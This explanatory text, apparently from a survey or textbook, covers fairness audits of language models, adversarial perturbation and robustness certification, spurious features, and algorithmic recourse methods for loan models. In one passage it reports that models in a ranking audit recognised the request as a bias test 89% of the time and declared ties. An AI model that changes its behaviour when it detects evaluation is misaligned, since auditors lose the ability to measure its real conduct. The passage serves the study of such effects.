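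*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), by the inventors of counterfactual fairness, replies to this kind of worry. It argues that any idea of fairness relies on assumptions about how the world works, and that a causal model makes them explicit. This is an advantage because a critic of the lender can see the 10 and dispute it. But it won't satisfy Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who object to the form of the equation rather than the number in it.

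### Name swaps in language models

Most recent audits of language models avoid the problem by changing only a signal of race or sex, usually a name. In one of the largest, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) made four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real job advertisements. The two candidates in a pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. Each of 14 models played a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to give each candidate in the 24,024 pairs a phone interview.

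The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for White names than for Black names. A large experiment with real American employers had found a gap of 1.6 points. All the models from 2024 or later either showed no clear difference or favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, and most of the newer models favored women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear difference by race or sex.

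Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training methods reversed the direction of the bias. The results fit this explanation, but only one of the 14 models dates from 2023, so the comparison has little data from before the change.

These averages also hide many individual changes. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. The answers favored the Black name in about 2,180 of these pairs and the White name in about 1,460, so most of the changes canceled out in the average, even though each one could mean that an applicant lost an interview because of their name.

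However, some of these changes may have nothing to do with race, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a test in which a clinical model changed its action in 8.7% of repeated runs. They use the term "noise floor" for the rate at which answers change when the input stays the same. Researchers running a paired test need to measure this rate before they attribute a changed answer to a changed name. Gao and colleagues used a setting that makes a model always pick its most likely next word, which should reduce the problem but doesn't guarantee identical answers in practice.

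Young and Matthews measured the noise floor in their own audit. They gave 17 models descriptions of patients in pain and varied the patient's race and sex, either by stating them or through a name. They used two names per group so that a reaction to one name would not be mistaken for a reaction to the whole group. In the larger of their two studies, none of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Pain ratings differed by less than one point on a scale from 0 to 10.

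The opioid results are less reassuring because the smaller study could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points between groups. The choice of model and settings affected the responses far more than the patient's identity did. The same White male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another.

### When the test itself affects the result

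*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) examines how much the results of discrimination tests depend on the form of the test. The researchers sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction. Applications with Black names were rated 0.047 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5. In the rankings, being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 positions, which was at least comparable to any effect of race or sex.

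A finding of "no difference" means little if the test could not have detected one, so Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to check their analysis. It estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48. Its estimate for a disparity of 0.10 was much less certain, at 0.08 with a margin of error that included zero. Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out all but a very small penalty in the hiring rankings, but not in lending or triage.

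The simplest paired test was uninformative in the ranking format because a model that saw the same application under four names side by side always declared a tie. It did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The researchers therefore gave the candidates in each list applications of different quality and rotated the names among the applications, so that any effect of race would show up only across many lists.

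The text around the application can also affect the prediction. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the wording of job advertisements. Some models favored non-White candidates when the advertisement used inclusive language, and some penalized them when it used language about "cultural fit". A tester who used only one advertisement could have concluded that a model was biased in either direction, depending on the wording.

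All these audits share the limitation of paired tests. A name swap doesn't change which school someone went to or which jobs they held, though their race may have affected both. Even without a name, a résumé can reveal information about the writer's identity. Young and Matthews cite a study in which such information leaked through the prose of anonymized résumés in nine models.

### Looking for discrimination in explanations

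Another way to test for discrimination is to show people an explanation of each decision and let them judge whether the model discriminated. In *Discrimination Exposed?*, Skirzynski, Danks and Ustun (2025) tested this method. They trained participants to use the explanations and controlled what participants believed about the situation, to rule out inexperience and prior suspicion as causes of the result. Ustun (2025) summarized the finding as showing that explanations did not help people detect discrimination even under ideal conditions.

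Proxies are probably one reason. In a lending task, *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that explanations helped people notice bias when the model used the protected attribute itself, but not when it used a proxy. In the income example, a correct explanation of the refusal would mention only income, so a reader would have to know already that A affects income to notice the bias.

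Explanations can also make people trust a model more. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), participants who received the most information about a discriminatory model agreed with it 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. Those who received the most information were also more likely to follow the model when it was wrong.

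Visual explanations did no better in *Do explanations expose bias?* (2025), where participants saw maps of the pixels that had influenced two face-recognition models and chose between the models. When one model was fair and the other had a bias involving dark-skinned faces, participants picked the fair one 52.8% of the time, close to chance. When the bias involved light-skinned faces, they preferred the biased model 58.1% of the time. Explanations can still be useful, but someone who suspects that a model uses race would do better to change the race in the input and run the model again.

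### Adversarial perturbation

Robustness tests use the same comparison, but the tester often limits the size of the change instead of specifying the exact change. For an input x and a small limit ε, the tester looks for the change δ, no larger than ε, that makes the model's output f(x + δ) as wrong as possible. This change is called an adversarial perturbation. If it leaves the decision the same, so does every other change within the limit.

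Random noise is a poor substitute for this search. Suppose a model takes an image of 32 by 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, multiplies each number by 0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. If every number can move by 8/255, or about 0.031, the worst change moves each one in the harmful direction, and the output shifts by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.031 ≈ 0.96. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel and the typical shift is about 0.017, 55 times smaller. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy used this argument in 2014 to explain why changes too small to see can fool image classifiers.

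For a real network, the gradient at the input shows which direction increases the model's error fastest. The gradient changes as the input moves, so the usual attack takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and keeping the total change within the limit. This requires access to the model's internals or many queries.

The search can fail even when a damaging change exists. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recent defenses against adversarial attacks and found that seven relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker. With better attacks, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. These defenses had made damaging changes harder to find but left the models as vulnerable as before.

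### Certification

A certificate is a proof that no change within a given size alters the decision. The loan model from earlier is simple enough to certify by hand. Let its three features take any value between 0 and 1, and suppose each can rise by up to r from the refused applicant's (0, 0, 0). Every term of the formula grows with the features, so the highest possible score is the one at (r, r, r):

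20 + 30r + 10r + 10r + 20r² = 20 + 50r + 20r²

This reaches the threshold of 50 exactly when r = 0.5, so the refusal is certain for any limit below 0.5. At r = 0.55, the score is about 53.6 and the bank approves, but someone who used only the slopes at (0, 0, 0) would leave out the 20r² and conclude that the refusal was safe up to 0.6.

A neural network has too many terms for this, so a common method starts with the range of values that each feature can take, computes the range of outputs that each unit in the first layer can produce, and continues layer by layer to the final output. If every value in the final range leads to the same decision, this proves that no change within the input ranges can alter the decision. But the computed ranges are often too wide. Suppose two units always output the same number as each other, somewhere between 0 and 1, and a third unit subtracts one from the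 other. The result is always 0, but a calculation from the ranges alone allows anything from −1 to 1. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that any change would alter the decision.

Attacks and certificates thus limit a model's true robustness from opposite sides. The share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack is at least as high as its true robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed on more of them. The share with a certificate is at most as high. Published figures also depend on the images and on what counts as a small change:

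| Result | Images | Allowed change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | every color value by up to 8/255 | 74% under attack |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | CIFAR-10 | every color value by up to 8/255 | 40% certified |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes) | total distance of up to 0.5 | 71% certified |

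The two CIFAR-10 results allow the same changes to the images but come from different networks, so the difficulty of proving robustness explains only part of the 34-point gap between them. Zhang's network has an unusual design that makes proofs easy but somewhat lowers its accuracy on unchanged images.

The ImageNet figure is higher mainly because its limit is on total distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A distance of 0.5, spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each color value by about a third of one of the 255 brightness steps. Changing every value by 8 steps, as on CIFAR-10, would far exceed that limit.

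Carlini and colleagues used randomized smoothing, for which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter had proved a robustness guarantee in 2019. The system adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If a share p of all possible noisy copies gives that answer, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then no change to the image smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.84, this limit is about 0.5. The system estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. The guarantee also covers only the most common answer across the noisy copies, and the underlying network may still be easy to fool on a single image.

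All these figures assume that the right answer stays the same when the image changes, which isn't always true. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some of the altered CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off at about 90%, because some of the images no longer matched their labels. The assumption is even less suitable for loans. A bank with a threshold of 50 must treat someone at 49.9 differently from someone at 50, so every applicant could receive a certificate only if none were near the threshold.

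### Spurious features

A model can be stable under tiny changes and still rely on something it should ignore, such as a spurious feature, which is correlated with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. In 2018, John Zech and others described an example using chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the X-rays from one system and 1% of those from the other. A network could identify which system an X-ray came from with more than 99.9% accuracy, so a model trained on X-rays from both could predict pneumonia well by recognizing the hospital system.

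If the clue is a visible mark, the tester can paste it onto X-rays of healthy patients and remove it from X-rays of sick ones. The predictions should stay the same. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and others used this kind of test on an image classifier that had learned to recognize horses partly from a photographer's tag in the corner of many horse pictures. When they put the tag on a picture of a sports car, the model classified it as a horse.

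Testing for a feature named in advance takes far fewer runs of the model than searching for an unknown one. Finding an unknown ten-pixel watermark by random queries could take 22 million runs in the example from Bilodeau and colleagues, but checking a suspected one takes two runs per image. The drawback is that the tester must already suspect the watermark. Pasting or erasing something also changes the image in other ways, so a careful tester repeats the edit with a meaningless mark of the same size. If the prediction changes just as much, the model may be reacting to the edit rather than the watermark.

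Some spurious features are spread across the whole image. A scanner can affect the contrast everywhere, for example, and a tester who tries to remove that effect may also change how the lungs look. It is then better to test the model on real X-rays from somewhere else. Given one X-ray that showed pneumonia and one that did not, Zech's model gave the pneumonia X-ray the higher score 93% of the time on new images from the two hospital systems it had trained on, but only 82% of the time on images from a third. Some of that drop may be due to differences in the patients or in how doctors labeled the images, which this kind of test can't hold fixed.

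## The recourse question: finding a change the person can make

A recourse question is a sensitivity question in reverse. The person knows which decision she wants and needs to find a change that produces it. Of the seven possible edits to the refused applicant's input, five raise her score to 50 or more. To advise her, someone has to work out which of those five changes she could make in her own life, and which of those would be easiest.

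### The nearest counterfactual

Wachter and colleagues leave aside what the person can do and look for the altered input that is closest to the original. Write x for the original input, x′ for the altered one, y′ for the desired output and d for a measure of distance. Their method solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalizes missing the desired output, and the second penalizes moving away from the original input. The number λ sets how heavily the first penalty counts relative to the second. The search finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′.

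Suppose each unit of distance adds one point to the score and an applicant needs 30 more points. With λ = 0.05, the best compromise is a gain of 20 points, because going further would add more distance than it removed in penalty. With λ = 0.5 the gain is 29, and with λ = 5 it is 29.9. The gain never quite reaches 30, so a lender that approves scores of 50 or more should set the target slightly above 50. Otherwise an applicant who follows the advice could reach 49.9 and be refused again.

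For a neural network, the search can use the algorithm that trained the model, adjusting the input instead of the weights. It can settle on an answer that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result. The search for an adversarial perturbation is almost the same, and they call such a perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". Both searches can return an input that no real case would have.

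The choice of d largely decides the answer. Wachter and colleagues recommend

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between people's values of feature k and the middle value. Dividing by it makes a change count as small if the feature varies a lot from person to person. They compared this measure with two others on their law school data. One of the students was white, with a college grade average of 2.7 and an entrance exam score of 18.3, and the model predicted a below-average first-year grade. Each measure gives a different "closest" way for this student to get an average prediction:

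| Distance measure | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| (original values) | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared differences, unscaled | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, scaled by standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute differences, scaled by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

The unscaled measure counts one grade point the same as one exam point, although grades vary far less, so it leads to a recommended grade average of 8.4 on what is normally a four-point scale. Scaling fixes this, and the last measure also leaves the grade average unchanged, which makes the result easier to explain. Squaring the differences penalizes one large change more than several small ones of the same total size, but using absolute differences doesn't, so it tends to concentrate the change in a few features.

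The data record race as 0 or 1, but searches that could vary it freely gave it values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran the search once with race set to 0 and once with it set to 1, and kept the closer result.

### From a counterfactual to an action

The recommended distance doesn't work for the loan example. If more than half of the people share the same value of a yes-or-no feature, its MAD is zero, and the formula divides by zero. A simple alternative is to count the features that change. By this measure, the refused applicant's nearest counterfactual is a clean payment record, which takes her score to exactly 50. Every other edit that leads to approval changes at least two features.

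If the bank has confused her payments with someone else's, correcting the record will get her the loan. But if the missed payments are real and the bank counts any from the past six years, she can't have a clean record until they are more than six years old. Until then C stays at 0, and her only recourse is to raise both her income and her savings, for a score of 60, even though the nearest counterfactual changes only one feature.

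A measure of distance between inputs couldn't have shown this on its own, because it depends on how long the bank counts missed payments. Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, make the same distinction with a job applicant, who can learn to program in Python but can't change their native language. Some features fall in between. In one of the counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues computed for a diabetes model, a patient would have had a risk score of 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3. She can't choose that level directly, so she would still need to know what treatment or diet would produce it.

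### Searching only among permitted actions

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* builds such limits into the search. Its method is for linear models, whose score is a weighted sum of the features.

The analyst first defines the set of permitted actions, which lists the allowed changes to each feature. For an immutable feature, the only allowed change is zero. Some features can change in only one direction. For example, a person can gain a doctorate but can't lose one. The analyst can also add rules that link features, such as allowing at most one feature in a group to change. Limits on the size of a change also matter. If income can rise without limit, almost any model that favors higher incomes technically offers recourse, even if an applicant would have to go from $50,000 to $1 million. The paper recommends generous limits, to avoid false claims that recourse is impossible, and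 uses the cost to show when a required change is extreme.

The cost function comes next. The paper proposes two, both in percentiles, so that dollars and months become comparable. For audits, it uses the largest shift in any one feature:

cost = maxⱼ |Qⱼ(xⱼ + aⱼ) − Qⱼ(xⱼ)|

Here aⱼ is the change in feature j, and Qⱼ gives the share of the population at or below a given value of that feature. If the easiest successful action scores 0.25 on this function, the person must move at least one feature by 25 percentiles. The function assigns the same difficulty to moving five features by 25 percentiles as to moving one.

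For advice to individuals, the paper instead adds up the changes on a logarithmic scale, so gaining a percentile counts as harder near the top. Going from the 50th to the 55th percentile adds log(0.50/0.45), or about 0.11, while going from the 90th to the 95th adds log(0.10/0.05), or about 0.69. By default, both functions treat a percentile of income and a percentile of savings as equally hard to gain, though an expert can adjust this.

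The search itself is an integer program, which is an optimization problem with variables that must be whole numbers. Each permitted change has a variable that is 1 if the person makes the change and 0 if not. The program picks one option per feature, including "no change", and the points gained must cover the shortfall:

Σ wⱼaⱼ ≥ threshold − current score

Standard software finds the easiest combination of changes that meets this condition, or proves that none exists. It doesn't have to try every combination, because it discards a whole group when even the most favorable member would fail the condition. In the paper's experiments, the search took less than a tenth of a second per person.

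The loan model isn't linear, because of its product term, but a small trick makes it so. We add a feature B that is 1 exactly when H and S are both 1, and the score becomes 20 + 30C + 10H + 10S + 20B. The applicant is 30 points short and can't change C, so she needs

10h + 10s + 20b ≥ 30

where h, s and b are the changes in H, S and B. If b is 0, she can gain at most 10 points, because changing both H and S would make b equal to 1. So b must be 1, which requires both changes and gives her 40 points. Since this is the only action that works, the cost function makes no difference to the answer. It would matter if she could also clear her record, because she would then have to choose between doing that and raising both income and savings.

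If the bank's threshold were 65, she would be 45 points short and could still gain only 40, which proves that no permitted action would get her the loan. A search for counterfactuals that finds none is much weaker evidence, because it may have missed one. The proof requires an exact description of the model. For other nonlinear models, the paper suggests a linear approximation near the person's input, which may find an action but can't prove that none exists.

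In one experiment, the researchers trained nine versions of a credit model on data from 30,000 people, varying a setting that pushes weights toward zero. The versions were about equally accurate, but the strongest setting raised the median cost of recourse from 0.20 to 0.39 and left some people with no recourse. The researchers traced the missing recourse to a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted. Replacing it with a feature that records only recent defaults would let people recover from an old one.

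In another experiment, they left people under 35 out of the training data, which is roughly what happens when young adults have too little credit history to appear in it. The median young adult then had to move some feature by at least 66 percentiles, compared with 14 under a model trained on everyone. Both models approved the same share of people overall.

The method is only as sensible as the set of actions it is given. In this second experiment, the researchers allowed every feature to change except age and number of dependents. One list of options for a 28-year-old included being 60 to 89 days late on one more payment.

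### Offering several options

The action that a formula ranks as easiest may not be the easiest for a particular person, so many methods return several actions. Wachter and colleagues suggest keeping the various answers that their search reaches from different starting points. If one answer requires changing something the person can't change, another may still be possible.

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* gives a more systematic way to produce a list. The method finds the easiest action, rules out changing that same combination of features, and searches again until it has enough options or none remain. For one person the credit model refused, the options included making a latest payment of $790 instead of nothing, or paying $515 and having two months with a zero balance instead of one. The refused loan applicant's list would have one entry.

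If she could also clear her record, the list would contain the five edits, out of the seven in the table, that lead to approval. Three of these combine a clean record with unnecessary changes. Greene and colleagues' definition of a counterfactual explanation excludes those three, because it requires that no part of the change be enough by itself. That leaves two entries: a clean record, or high income with high savings.

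DiCE, which Ramaravind Mothilal, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan introduced in 2020, searches for several counterfactuals at once and rewards variety among them. *GradCFA* (Sanderson, Mao and Woo, 2025) uses the same reward. The reward is the determinant of a table of similarities between the counterfactuals, where two counterfactuals at distance t have similarity 1/(1 + t). For two counterfactuals with similarity k, the determinant is 1 − k². It is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 if they are at distance 1, and about 0.94 at distance 3. Extra distance soon adds little to the reward, which makes it easier to meet the other goal of keeping the counterfactuals close to the original input.

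DiCE lets users choose which features may change and within what range. Sanderson and colleagues add limits on direction, so that age can only increase, and a penalty for options far from any real case. A varied list may still contain no option that the person can carry out.

The party that decides which options to show may have its own interests. Greene and colleagues describe a platform on which advertisers bid to place ads next to explanations, so that an applicant who needs Python would see an ad for a Python course. They warn of "spam explanations", which include unnecessary features to raise the explanation's value to advertisers.

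### People with no recourse

A lender can check for people with no recourse before it starts using a model. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, call this recourse verification. Their method lists every input a person could reach through permitted actions (the reachable set) and runs the model on each one. The person has recourse if the model approves any of these inputs, and has none if it refuses them all. If the list is incomplete and the model refuses every input on it, the method can't determine whether the person has recourse.

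The refused applicant's reachable set has four members:

| Reachable input (C, H, S) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 20 | refused |
| (0, 1, 0) | 30 | refused |
| (0, 0, 1) | 30 | refused |
| (0, 1, 1) | 60 | approved |

The answer for her is "yes". If the search had stopped after three inputs, the question would have been left undecided. Another applicant has the same features but can't earn more because he is caring for a parent. For him, the set contains only (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the answer is "no".

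A bank usually doesn't know about circumstances like his. Kothari and colleagues recommend using only limits that nobody could dispute, such as the fact that people don't get younger. If the test then finds no action that works, nobody with those features has one, because personal limits can only remove actions. If it does find one, a particular person may still be unable to take it, so the test can't prove that a model shuts nobody out.

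The reachable set doesn't depend on the model, so an auditor can build it once and use it to test many models, including ones too complicated for an integer program. But the set grows exponentially with the number of features. Kothari and colleagues reduce the work by splitting the features into groups that can change independently, building a set for each group and then combining the sets.

A model's error rate is sometimes enough to show that an applicant has recourse, without running the model on her reachable set. Suppose a data set contains 1,000 people who repaid their loans, and 50 of them have features that the applicant could reach. A model that refused her whole reachable set would wrongly refuse all 50, or 5% of those who repaid. So any model that wrongly refuses fewer than 5% of those who repaid must approve at least one input within her reach.

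Kothari and colleagues tested three kinds of model on three consumer credit data sets, using only limits that apply to everyone. XGBoost, one of the three, combines many decision trees that it trains one after another. These are the shares of refused people with no recourse:

| Data set | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit lines (5,842 people) | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
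| German credit (1,000) | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit (120,268) | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

No model type does best on all three. On the home equity data, XGBoost and the random forest were about equally accurate, so Kothari and colleagues suggest choosing XGBoost because it leaves fewer people without recourse. That advice may not hold for another training run. *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, which shares an author with their paper, reports the same figures for the other two model types on this data set but 53.1% for XGBoost, probably because the two XGBoost models had different settings. A lender would therefore have to audit the exact model it plans to use.

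For 42.1% of the people whom the XGBoost model refused on the home equity data, DiCE recommended an action that broke at least one of the limits. For another 21.1%, it found no action, although recourse existed. Of all the people refused, 77.7% had recourse, but only about 15% received an action they could take. The integer program from *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* gave impossible advice similarly often, to 41.1% of the people whom logistic regression refused.

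In these tests, both methods could only enforce limits on one feature at a time. They could keep age from falling, but they couldn't require age to rise by two years when the length of an account history rose by two years. With only these limits, about 99% of the people refused by logistic regression appeared to have recourse, but only 77.8% actually did.

People without recourse may also be missing from the data that could correct the model. A lender learns who repays only from the people it approves, so someone it always refuses never gets the chance to show that they would have repaid.

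Testing people one by one can also miss those who aren't in the data. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that searches for regions of inputs in which nobody can change their prediction, and describes each region in readable terms. With a threshold of 65 in the loan example, one such region would be everyone without a clean record, because none of them could score more than 60. The method takes seconds on real data sets, and in the paper's experiments it found regions that individual tests missed.

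### Scoring features by responsiveness

Many lenders tell refused applicants which features mattered most, partly because of legal requirements to give reasons. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* proposes ranking features by whether changing them would help. The responsiveness score of feature j for a person with input x is

μⱼ(x) = share of the permitted changes to feature j that lead to the desired decision

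A score of 0 means no change to this feature alone would be enough, and a score of 1 means any permitted change would be. If changing one feature necessarily changes another, the calculation includes both. The method tries every permitted change for features with a limited number of values, and a random sample of permitted changes for continuous features.

A high score doesn't mean the change is easy. Suppose an applicant earns $40,000 and would get the loan at $60,000. If the analyst allows incomes up to $100,000, two-thirds of the possible raises are large enough. If the limit is $1 million, 98% are. The applicant needs the same $20,000 raise in both cases.

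The researchers compared the scores with two standard attribution methods on the same three credit data sets. One was LIME, and the other was SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. Each method listed up to four features per refused person. They also tried a version of SHAP that left out features nobody can change. The results for logistic regression, as shares of all refused people, were:

| Data set | Could succeed by changing one feature | LIME listed such a feature | SHAP listed such a feature | SHAP without unchangeable features |
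|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity | 41.0% | 7.3% | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| German credit | 74.2% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 34.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 34.5% | 53.2% | 66.9% |

The paper emphasizes that 77.3% of SHAP's lists for the home equity data contained no feature that would help on its own. This includes the 59% of refused people for whom no such feature existed, so no method could have listed one. Among the people who did have one, SHAP listed at least one for 55% and LIME for 18%. These rates are a fairer measure of how well the methods choose features, but they are still poor. On the German data, SHAP listed no such feature for anyone who had one. Leaving out unchangeable features helped in all three cases but didn't solve the problem, because changing one of the remaining features may not be enough to alter the decision.

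Knowing which feature to change may not be enough, because a person may also need to know how much to change it and in which direction. The researchers trained an XGBoost model on the Give Me Some Credit data with continuous features and tested 500 random changes per feature for each of 23,459 people the model refused. One person was using 99% of their available credit. The model would approve them at 66%, refuse them at 55%, and approve them again below about 50%. Another person earned $4,100 a month and, by changing only their income, could get approved only if they earned at least $581 less.

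Responsiveness scores identified at least one helpful feature for 69% of the refused people in this test. But they identified a feature that worked in the direction people would expect, and kept working beyond some threshold, for only 32%. LIME and SHAP did so for about 6%. A list of feature names can therefore mislead people unless it also states how far to change each feature and in which direction.

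### When only a joint change works

In the loan example, income and savings each have a responsiveness score of 0, even though raising both would get the applicant the loan. The applicant who is caring for his parent also has scores of 0 but has no recourse at all, so the scores don't show which of the two has recourse.

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* acknowledges that people whose scores are all zero may have no recourse or may need to change two or more features together. The second group is often large. On the home equity data, 36.8% of the people whom logistic regression refused could be approved only by changing several features together. The paper suggests highlighting combinations of features for them, or warning them that the features don't work independently.

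Scoring pairs of features would be enough for the loan applicant, since the only permitted action that changes both income and savings succeeds. The home equity data have 31 changeable features, and therefore 465 pairs and 4,495 groups of three. A reachable set covers combinations of every size, but only if someone can list it in full.

In *Responsiveness Verification*, Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025) replace the full list with a random sample of permitted actions, including ones that combine several changes, and measure the share that produces the desired decision. For the refused applicant this share is one in four, counting doing nothing as an action, so her case no longer looks hopeless. She still needs to know which action succeeds, because the share alone doesn't identify it.

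Sampling also works for continuous features, but it can't give a certain answer. To conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of actions succeed, an auditor must sample at least 299 random actions and see all of them fail. But a person may need only one action that works. If the only successful action requires setting ten yes-or-no features in exactly the right way, and all combinations are equally likely, then 1 in 1,024 random actions succeeds. A sample of 299 would miss it about three times out of four. The auditor would then correctly conclude that fewer than 1% of actions succeed, even though the person has recourse.

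## Whether recourse holds when the person acts on it

The refused applicant can get the loan by raising both her income and her savings, but this may take two years, and the recommendation may no longer work by the time she reapplies. Her higher income may have changed her other features, the bank may have replaced its model, and thousands of other people may have acted on the same advice.

### Actions with side effects

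Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use a loan model with two features:

Score = salary + 5 × bank balance

The lender approves scores of 225,000 or more. Someone with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 scores 200,000, which is 25,000 short. If nothing else changes, they need a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

But suppose people save 30% of their salary, so that

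Balance = 0.3 × salary + U

where U stands for everything else that affects the balance. We can work out the effect of a raise with the same three steps as in the test for counterfactual fairness. First, U must be 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500. Second, we set the salary to $85,000 and keep U as it is. Third, we recompute the balance, which is 25,500 + 2,500 = $28,000. The new score is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough.

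A search for the nearest counterfactual misses this option. It recommends adding $5,000 to the balance, which takes about twice as much effort as the raise when effort is measured as a share of each feature's range. The raise moves the input farther from the original because it changes both features, but the person has to work on only one of them. Causal recourse therefore minimizes the effort of the action instead of the distance between the inputs, and includes the action's side effects when checking the decision.

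Karimi and colleagues also tried this on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man whom the model classed as risky, the nearest counterfactual amounted to waiting six years. Causal recourse was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which took 42% less effort by their measure. For 50 such people, following the counterfactual advice took on average 39% more effort than causal recourse under one model and 65% more under another. The researchers fitted the causal model themselves, and these figures depend on it being right.

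Side effects can also work against the person. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that requires income to exceed spending by at least 1 unit. An applicant has an income of 1 and spends 0.5, so a raise of 0.5 would be enough if her spending stayed the same. If she spends 60% of any raise, a raise of 0.5 widens the gap by only 0.2, and she needs a raise of 0.5/(1 − 0.6) = 1.25. If she spends all of any raise, no raise will qualify her for the loan.

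### When the causes are only partly known

Causal recourse requires knowing which features affect which others and by how much, and people rarely know this. But Karimi and colleagues point out that methods that ignore causes also rely on the usually false causal assumption that no feature affects any other.

Even a perfect experiment may not reveal what an action would do for one person. Plečko and colleagues show this with an abstract example, which we can think of as a training course that affects a test score. A model accepts anyone who scores at least 1. Without the course, a person scores U, which is normally distributed around 0. In one world, the course changes the score to 1 + U, and in another it changes it to 1 − U. Since U is symmetric around 0, a randomized trial would give the same results in both worlds. But someone who scored 0.5 without the course would score 1.5 with it in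 the first world and be accepted, and would still score 0.5 in the second and be rejected. An analyst can rule out the second world by assuming that hidden factors simply add to the score, but the trial data cannot confirm this assumption.

A person's circumstances may also change between attempts. In another example from Plečko and colleagues, a student fails an exam and can retake it two weeks later. The score is

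Score = office hours + 2 × ability − stress + sleep

where office hours is 1 for students who attended their teaching assistants' office hours and 0 for the rest, and the pass mark is 1. The other three quantities vary independently, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The student did not attend and scored 0. If everything else stayed the same, attending would bring the score to exactly 1, a certain pass. But stress and sleep will be different on the day of the retake, which lowers the probability of passing to 50%. By the same calculation, a student who ignores the advice has a 29% chance, so attending adds 21 percentage points.

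Data from a single round of applications can't show how much of a person's hidden circumstances will carry over to the next round. Plečko and colleagues suggest computing the chance of success under several assumptions about the carry-over, then estimating it from people who have acted and reapplied. In simulations based on home equity data, results from 500 such people usually revealed when the assumed pattern was wrong. The estimate may be less reliable because only refused people reapply, and those who choose to may be unusual. The method can correct for that choice only if the choice depends on features in the data.

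### Acceptance without improvement

Suppose the refused applicant finds a better-paid job and then borrows money from a relative for the week of her application. H and S are now both 1, so she scores 60 and gets the loan, but the borrowed money has not made her more likely to repay the loan. She has achieved acceptance (a better decision) without the improvement in the predicted outcome that high savings normally indicate.

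König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) point out in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* that counterfactual explanations and causal recourse both aim only at acceptance. In their example, a hospital uses a model to turn away visitors who probably have Covid. The model's inputs are vaccination status and symptoms, and it admits everyone without symptoms. Hiding symptoms is easier than getting vaccinated, so causal recourse recommends cough drops. The causal model is correct, and the advice gets people admitted. But about 95% of the people the hospital first turned away have Covid, and they still have it when they come back.

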